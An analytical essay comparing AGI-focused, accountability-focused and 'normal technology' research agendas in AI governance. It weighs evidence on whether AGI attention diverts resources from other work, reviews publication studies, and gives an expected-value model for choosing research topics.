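In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts on what companies trying to build AGI should do. Their paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, was an early governance study to use the term in its title. Schuett's objection to vague terms in laws applies less to a survey, because researchers can use a company's term for its goal without taking a view on whether the company will reach it.

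*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) treats AGI as close and very dangerous. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that started with technical research and turned towards policy in 2023. They think AI could become smarter than the smartest people in the 2020s or 2030s, and that human extinction is the likely result if governments carry on as they are. The paper lists about 400 research questions, most of them under four scenarios for how governments might respond.

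| Scenario | What happens | Some of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop frontier AI development, and eventually use them | Which computers would governments have to monitor? How could controls on chips enforce a long moratorium? How should governments respond to an AI emergency? |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | How can anyone measure the US lead? Which safety research should the project hand to AI first? How would its leaders recognise that their plan had become too dangerous? |
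| Light-Touch | Companies develop AI with little interference, much as they do now | How much should governments know about what companies are building? How can companies protect their models from thieves? |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects | Which methods of sabotage would work? Would they lead to war? How could rivals move from threats to a treaty? |

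Other questions would be useful to study in any scenario, such as how much AI models cost to run and how quickly their abilities are growing.

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under the halt, medium under the threat of sabotage and high in the other two scenarios. They still give the halt a medium risk of "bad lock-in", which includes a lasting global dictatorship. These ratings are their own judgements, but they are the reason most of the agenda concerns the halt, which Barnett and Scher consider the most credible way to avoid extinction.

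Some of their questions would be useful even if AGI never came. Companies have good reasons to protect any expensive software from theft, for example. Barnett and Scher also argue that people who doubt their warnings should still want an off switch, since being able to monitor and restrict AI would help against terrorism. A doubter could reply that such monitoring costs money and gives governments great power over computing. Other questions, such as how a national project could gain a decisive advantage over all other countries, have almost no use without extremely powerful AI.

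### Accountability for AI in use

AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how companies and governments use automated systems, has a very different agenda. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously but thinks AGI gets "outsized attention". Its researchers develop methods for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights. They tested chatbots before elections in Germany and Switzerland, and found that the safeguards against misinformation did not effectively recognise and protect regional candidates. They also investigate data centres' effects on nearby communities, the conditions of workers who train AI, and discrimination by algorithms.

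Müller and Spielkamp object that AGI starts as a possibility and then becomes an assumption that limits every other choice. Researchers who accept the assumption ask how to align superintelligence with human values, and stop asking which AI systems people want and who should build them. Müller and Spielkamp also suspect that researchers prefer dangers that are easy to model, though they admit that showing this would take empirical research. Their counterexample is a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weak democracies fail to coordinate, and countries then can't deal with threats to their existence. Anyone who expects AGI soon would have reason to study that chain too, because a treaty on AI would need governments capable of agreeing to one.

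Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticize longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. If trillions of possible future lives count, even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now. Their criticism works better against someone who multiplies a minute probability by an enormous number than against Barnett and Scher, who think the catastrophe is both likely and close. If they are right, it would kill people who are alive today, which people can object to without accepting longtermism. Müller and Spielkamp also call long-term risks convenient for AI companies because they don't threaten current business models, but a worldwide halt on frontier AI would threaten those models considerably.

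The AI Now Institute is more concerned with who counts as an expert. If people expect AGI to solve everything soon, AI experts can present themselves as authorities on medicine, education and work, while nurses and teachers are treated only as people affected by the change. In one of its examples, researchers reported in Nature that an automated laboratory had discovered more than 40 new materials, and two materials chemists then criticised the researchers for missing systematic errors. That laboratory was not AGI, so people can overlook specialists even when no one is promising AGI. But promising a machine that can do everything probably makes this more likely, because the promise doesn't indicate which specialists to consult.

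AI Now also thinks warnings about existential risk have reduced the policy debate to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down. That choice leaves out the question of who decides how a hospital uses AI, because a hospital could give its nurses a say or exclude them whether it adopts AI quickly or slowly.

### The "normal technology" position

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had criticised estimates of existential risk, offered an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions can remain in control of AI, and that it will change society over decades. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

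They separate steps that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work around them. A sudden breakthrough in the first step may not speed up the others much. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and learning, but took more than two decades because engineers couldn't risk injuring people while the cars learned.

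Narayanan and Kapoor also focus on power rather than intelligence. In their account, people could lose control of AI only after it became very capable and then used its abilities to gain power. They accept that AI's abilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from gaining power. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that this is possible and instead try to give powerful systems the right goals.

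This leads to a research agenda centred on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The essay divides proposals for resilience into four groups. Three of them should help whatever AI becomes:

- protecting democracy in general, including a free press and fair labour markets
- building up knowledge, for example through research on AI risks, transparency rules and more technical experts in government
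- preparing for specific dangers with early warnings, reports of accidents and protection for whistleblowers

The fourth group includes promoting competition and letting companies release models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures would help if AI is normal but might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from malicious users. The two pairs could therefore study the same model and disagree about whether releasing it reduced or increased risk.

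Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that most jobs will vanish suddenly, but it gives little protection against criminals. In a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adapt, and rely instead on defenders having the advantage. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws far faster than unaided people, yet these tools became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and want governments to invest in protecting them.

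They reject attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons require and which is hard to obtain, and that restrictions would delay AI's spread by a few months at most. Barnett and Scher consider chips a more promising bottleneck, since companies need many thousands of advanced ones to train a frontier model, though they concede that this could change. Researchers could help resolve this disagreement by measuring how quickly the cost of copying a leading model's abilities falls.

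Slow adoption is also less reassuring about the AI companies. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise around a new system, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training finishes. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is about this kind of use.

By November 2026 the "normal technology" authors were giving this possibility more attention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and list the automation of AI research among the subjects of their new organisation, STABL. They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles outside the laboratory. In one corner are people who expect superintelligence to sweep the obstacles aside, including many company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest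 critics. In the opposite corner are people who want to protect existing institutions from AI. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves among those who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and say too few people have joined them.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine, in which an enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and a sceptic answers that clinical trials will still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials, but then ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster, for instance by simulating some of it on computers. This is a useful question that the enthusiast and the sceptic might never reach. But Kapoor and colleagues drew the chart with their own position in the best corner, and it would misplace some other researchers. Barnett and Scher want to slow AI down, yet much of their agenda concerns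 institutions and obstacles, such as treaties and the supply of chips.

Critics of the industry have also objected to the label "normal". Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series of critical perspectives on AI in education.

### Questions under one framing and under several

The agendas overlap more than their authors' disagreements suggest. The table groups some of their questions by where they appear.

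| Where it appears | Research question |
|---|---|
| AGI soon only | How could a long moratorium on dangerous AI work? |
| AGI soon only | How could one country turn a lead in AI into dominance over the rest? |
| Accountability only | Do chatbots' safeguards protect regional candidates from misinformation? |
| Accountability only | Under what conditions do the people who train AI work? |
| Normal technology only | How could regulators speed up drug testing if AI speeds up drug discovery? |
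| Normal technology only | Which changes to workplaces allow people to benefit from AI? |
| AGI soon and normal technology | How quickly are AI's abilities improving? |
| AGI soon and normal technology | How much should companies reveal about the models they are building? |
| AGI soon and normal technology | Can governments restrict access to powerful AI, and for how long? |
| All three | How can societies stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands? |

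Two groups can want the same question answered for different reasons. Barnett and Scher might want companies to report large training runs so that governments can stop a dangerous one, while Narayanan and Kapoor might want the same reports so that hospitals get more time to prepare. A study of how to check the reports would serve both purposes. Kapoor and Narayanan also name transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people on both sides already support.

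Fist and Khan looked for common ground of this kind in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and wrote in response to an open letter in which employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. Fist and Khan were unsure how much automated research would speed up AI progress or how severe the risks would be, but thought governments should make some preparations anyway.

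### Whether AGI takes money and attention from other work

Critics of AGI often claim that it diverts resources from research on present harms. To show this, they need evidence that research on present harms would otherwise have received the money or attention. If a foundation with a fixed budget moves $2 million from research on discrimination to research on AGI, it has diverted the money. If the $2 million comes from a donor who would otherwise have spent it on malaria nets, research on discrimination has lost no funding.

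Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed academic papers on AI and existential risk, argue that resources devoted to one possible future are "inevitably" taken from another future or a present problem. This is true of a politician's time, which is fixed, but less clearly true of research funding, which can grow. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on public attention didn't measure research funding.

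Müller and Spielkamp support their version of the claim with a large sum. They write that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to "AI safety research focused on alignment". The figure has several weaknesses:

- It comes from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, not from the grant maker's own records.
- The sentence that contains it begins with "Since 2023", which refers to grants by OpenAI. A hurried reader could take the $336 million as spending since 2023 too, but a post from that year can't include later grants.
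- The title of the post refers to funding for AI safety, which is a wider category than alignment.
- Müller and Spielkamp give no matching total for research on accountability or present harms.

The last weakness matters most because even a correct sum can't show which kind of research received more money, or whether one grew at the other's expense.

As evidence of influence, Müller and Spielkamp also cite a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 it placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about long-term risks had access to an important office, but not that Heinrich neglected other questions as a result. They also looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 and found fewer research posts on AI's effects on society than on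 more speculative dangers. Vacancies on a single date are only a rough guide to how a company spends its money, since a team that has just filled its posts won't be advertising.

In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) similarly complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public discussion in September 2026, as they have about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on large AI experiments. Safety probably did dominate the news that month. Sinha names two triggers, a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The security incident had already happened, so it seems odd to count attention to it as a diversion from present harms.

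### What publication studies measure

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. They searched 102,329 papers, from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. After they discarded irrelevant papers with the help of a language model, 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors remained. Of these papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

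These totals are weak evidence against diversion. If safety had crowded ethics out of the big conferences, there would probably be many more safety papers than ethics papers, but the numbers are nearly equal. However, the totals don't show how much larger ethics research might have been without competition, and they don't cover funding.

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations took place within safety or within ethics. Safety authors chose other safety authors 73.5% of the time, and ethics authors chose other ethics authors 68.2% of the time. At those rates, for every 100 collaborations between the groups there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which is 491 out of 591, or 83.1%. If the members of both groups had chosen partners at random, about half of collaborations would have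 been within a group.

The calculation allows for only two groups, yet 2,328 of the 4,564 authors who published repeatedly, just over half, used both kinds of terms. Roytburg and Miller must have left these mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side. The 83.1% is therefore good evidence that specialists mostly work with specialists of the same kind, but it describes the whole field poorly.

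Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that 58.0% passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people. When they kept every collaboration but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, 52.9% of the chains still passed through the same 1%. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few individuals, but prolific authors connect people in almost any research network, so only about five percentage points of the 58.0% relate to the divide.

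The paper's abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the results in the main text are for the top 5% of authors. These authors carried 88.1% of the chains, compared with 86.4% after shuffling. A real but moderate gap between safety and ethics researchers is a clearer sign of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each group were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

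These numbers don't measure beliefs about AGI. Safety research includes work on systems that fail on unfamiliar data, and that work is useful for hospital scanners whether or not AGI is ever built. The sample is also limited to conference papers, so it leaves out reports like those from MIRI and AlgorithmWatch, where much governance research appears.

Bareis and colleagues studied work more closely connected to AGI. In September 2024 they searched two academic databases for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk. They found 233 results, removed 45 duplicates, and rejected 78 papers based on their abstracts and 29 more after closer reading. At least two reviewers read each of the remaining 81 papers in full.

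They found that many of these papers moved from discussing AI to discussing AGI without defining AGI, assumed that machines would eventually become conscious, and put precise numbers on very uncertain events. Almost none discussed the chips, investment, institutions or politics that advanced AI would depend on, even though a forecast that ignores the supply of chips could be wrong by decades.

However, the gap may reflect where Bareis and colleagues looked. They accepted only peer-reviewed papers from the two databases, and people who study AGI often publish elsewhere. Ajeya Cotra's forecast for Open Philanthropy is largely about the cost of computing, and Barnett and Scher ask dozens of questions about chips and treaties. Taking AGI seriously doesn't prevent a researcher from studying institutions. The review also credits Marc Andreessen with helping to make existential risk central to US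 policy, which is puzzling, since he is one of the best-known opponents of regulation based on that risk.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev put Andreessen in a group of his own. They compare a statement by MIRI, Andreessen's "techno-optimist" manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on marginalised communities. For each text they ask what future it describes, who would win and lose, how AI fits into the history of technology, and whether people can still change course. MIRI fears extinction and wants international limits on AI. Andreessen believes technology can solve any material problem and sees regulators as obstacles. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems, even when engineers know how to build them.

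Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each story narrows the choice of policies. People who fear extinction favour central control, accelerationists like Andreessen reject regulation, and some critical scholars come to see reform as futile. Their account of the three texts is plausible, but they call it a snapshot. People write manifestos to rally supporters, so they may consider a narrower range of policies there than in their research. MIRI's agenda, for example, covers four kinds of government response, including one in which companies carry on much as before.

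The choice of groups also affects which views a reader learns about. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) divides opinion into people who think AI is mostly hype, people who focus on superintelligence, and people who regard AI as a powerful but normal technology. An official who read only Oldenburg and Papyshev would learn about the accelerationists but miss the "normal technology" view.

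### Why separate communities don't prove that framing separated them

Suppose a computer scientist and a sociologist both think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. Because of their training, the computer scientist studies how to supervise very capable models and the sociologist studies how welfare offices use software. They go to different conferences, apply to different funders and never write a paper together. Roytburg and Miller's method would place them in separate communities, although they agree on how likely AGI is to arrive by 2035.

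Researchers' beliefs about AGI could also go together with their research topics without having determined them. A student might join a safety group because it had a vacancy, then come to expect AGI soon after two years among colleagues who already did. Or a funder might select researchers who share its interests and its opinions about AGI. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the separation comes from arguments over whether existential risk is a distraction and whether ethics research is practical enough for engineers, but they didn't test this.

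In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that an earlier 2025 essay of theirs became the most influential thing either had done. They took this as "a strong signal" to write more about the medium-term future and less about present-day effects. Readers' response prompted the change, which didn't require them to become more convinced that AGI was near.

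A better test would follow individual researchers over time. Many forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI closer in November 2026. If governance researchers who moved their own dates later switched topics more often than colleagues who didn't, framing would be a likelier cause. A funder could also run an experiment by sending some researchers, chosen at random, a call for proposals about "AGI" and sending the others the same call about "advanced AI", then comparing the questions the two groups proposed to study.

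### Choosing what to study under uncertainty

Researchers don't have to settle the dispute about AGI before choosing a project. Suppose a researcher has time for one of three studies, whose values here are invented. Study X, on how to enforce an international halt, is worth 10 units if AGI comes within the planning period and nothing otherwise. Study Y, on how small firms will adopt AI over the next 20 years without AGI, is worth 4 units if AGI doesn't come and nothing if it does. Study Z, on how to audit AI companies, is worth 5 units either way.

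If *p* is the chance that AGI comes within the period, the expected values are 10*p* for X, 4(1 − *p*) for Y and 5 for Z.

| Chance of AGI (*p*) | X | Y | Z | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Z |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 | Z |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1.6 | 5 | X |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | X |

X beats Z when *p* is above 0.5 and beats Y when *p* is above about 0.29, so someone who thinks AGI probably won't come can still have reason to prefer X to Y.

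People who treat AGI as pure speculation in effect round *p* down to 0, and people who treat it as certain round it up to 1. A researcher who estimates *p* at 0.6 but rounds it to 0 will choose Z and get 5 instead of the 6 from X. One who estimates it at 0.2 but rounds it to 1 will choose X and get 2 instead of the 5 from Z. Rounding to the nearer number would have given the right choice in both cases, which may be why rounding seems harmless.

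The errors are easier to see when a funder can pay for two studies. Suppose the funder puts *p* at 0.4, which makes X worth 4, Y worth 2.4 and Z worth 5. The best pair is X and Z, with a total of 9. If the funder rounds *p* down to 0, X appears to be worth nothing and Y appears to be worth 4. The funder then chooses Y and Z, which are worth 7.4 when *p* is 0.4.

Learning more about *p* is also valuable. At *p* = 0.6, the best single choice has an expected value of 6. A researcher who knew in advance whether AGI would come would choose X if it would and Z if it wouldn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Perfect foresight would therefore be worth 2 units. Nobody can have that, but even an imperfect test of whether AI can automate AI research could justify taking some time from X, Y or Z.

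The ranking changes again if studying AGI damages a researcher's reputation. Suppose colleagues ridicule anyone who works on X, which lowers the value of X by 2 units whatever happens later. At *p* = 0.6, X falls from 6 to 4 and Z becomes the better choice. X is now better than Z only if *p* is above 0.7.

If people ridicule the researcher only when AGI fails to arrive, the expected loss at *p* = 0.6 is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. X is then worth 5.2, still slightly more than Z. A researcher deciding whether to avoid AGI therefore needs to know in which outcomes their reputation would suffer, and by how much. Y can also hurt its author's reputation. If its author loses 2 units of credibility when AGI arrives, the value of Y at *p* = 0.6 falls from 1.6 to 0.4.
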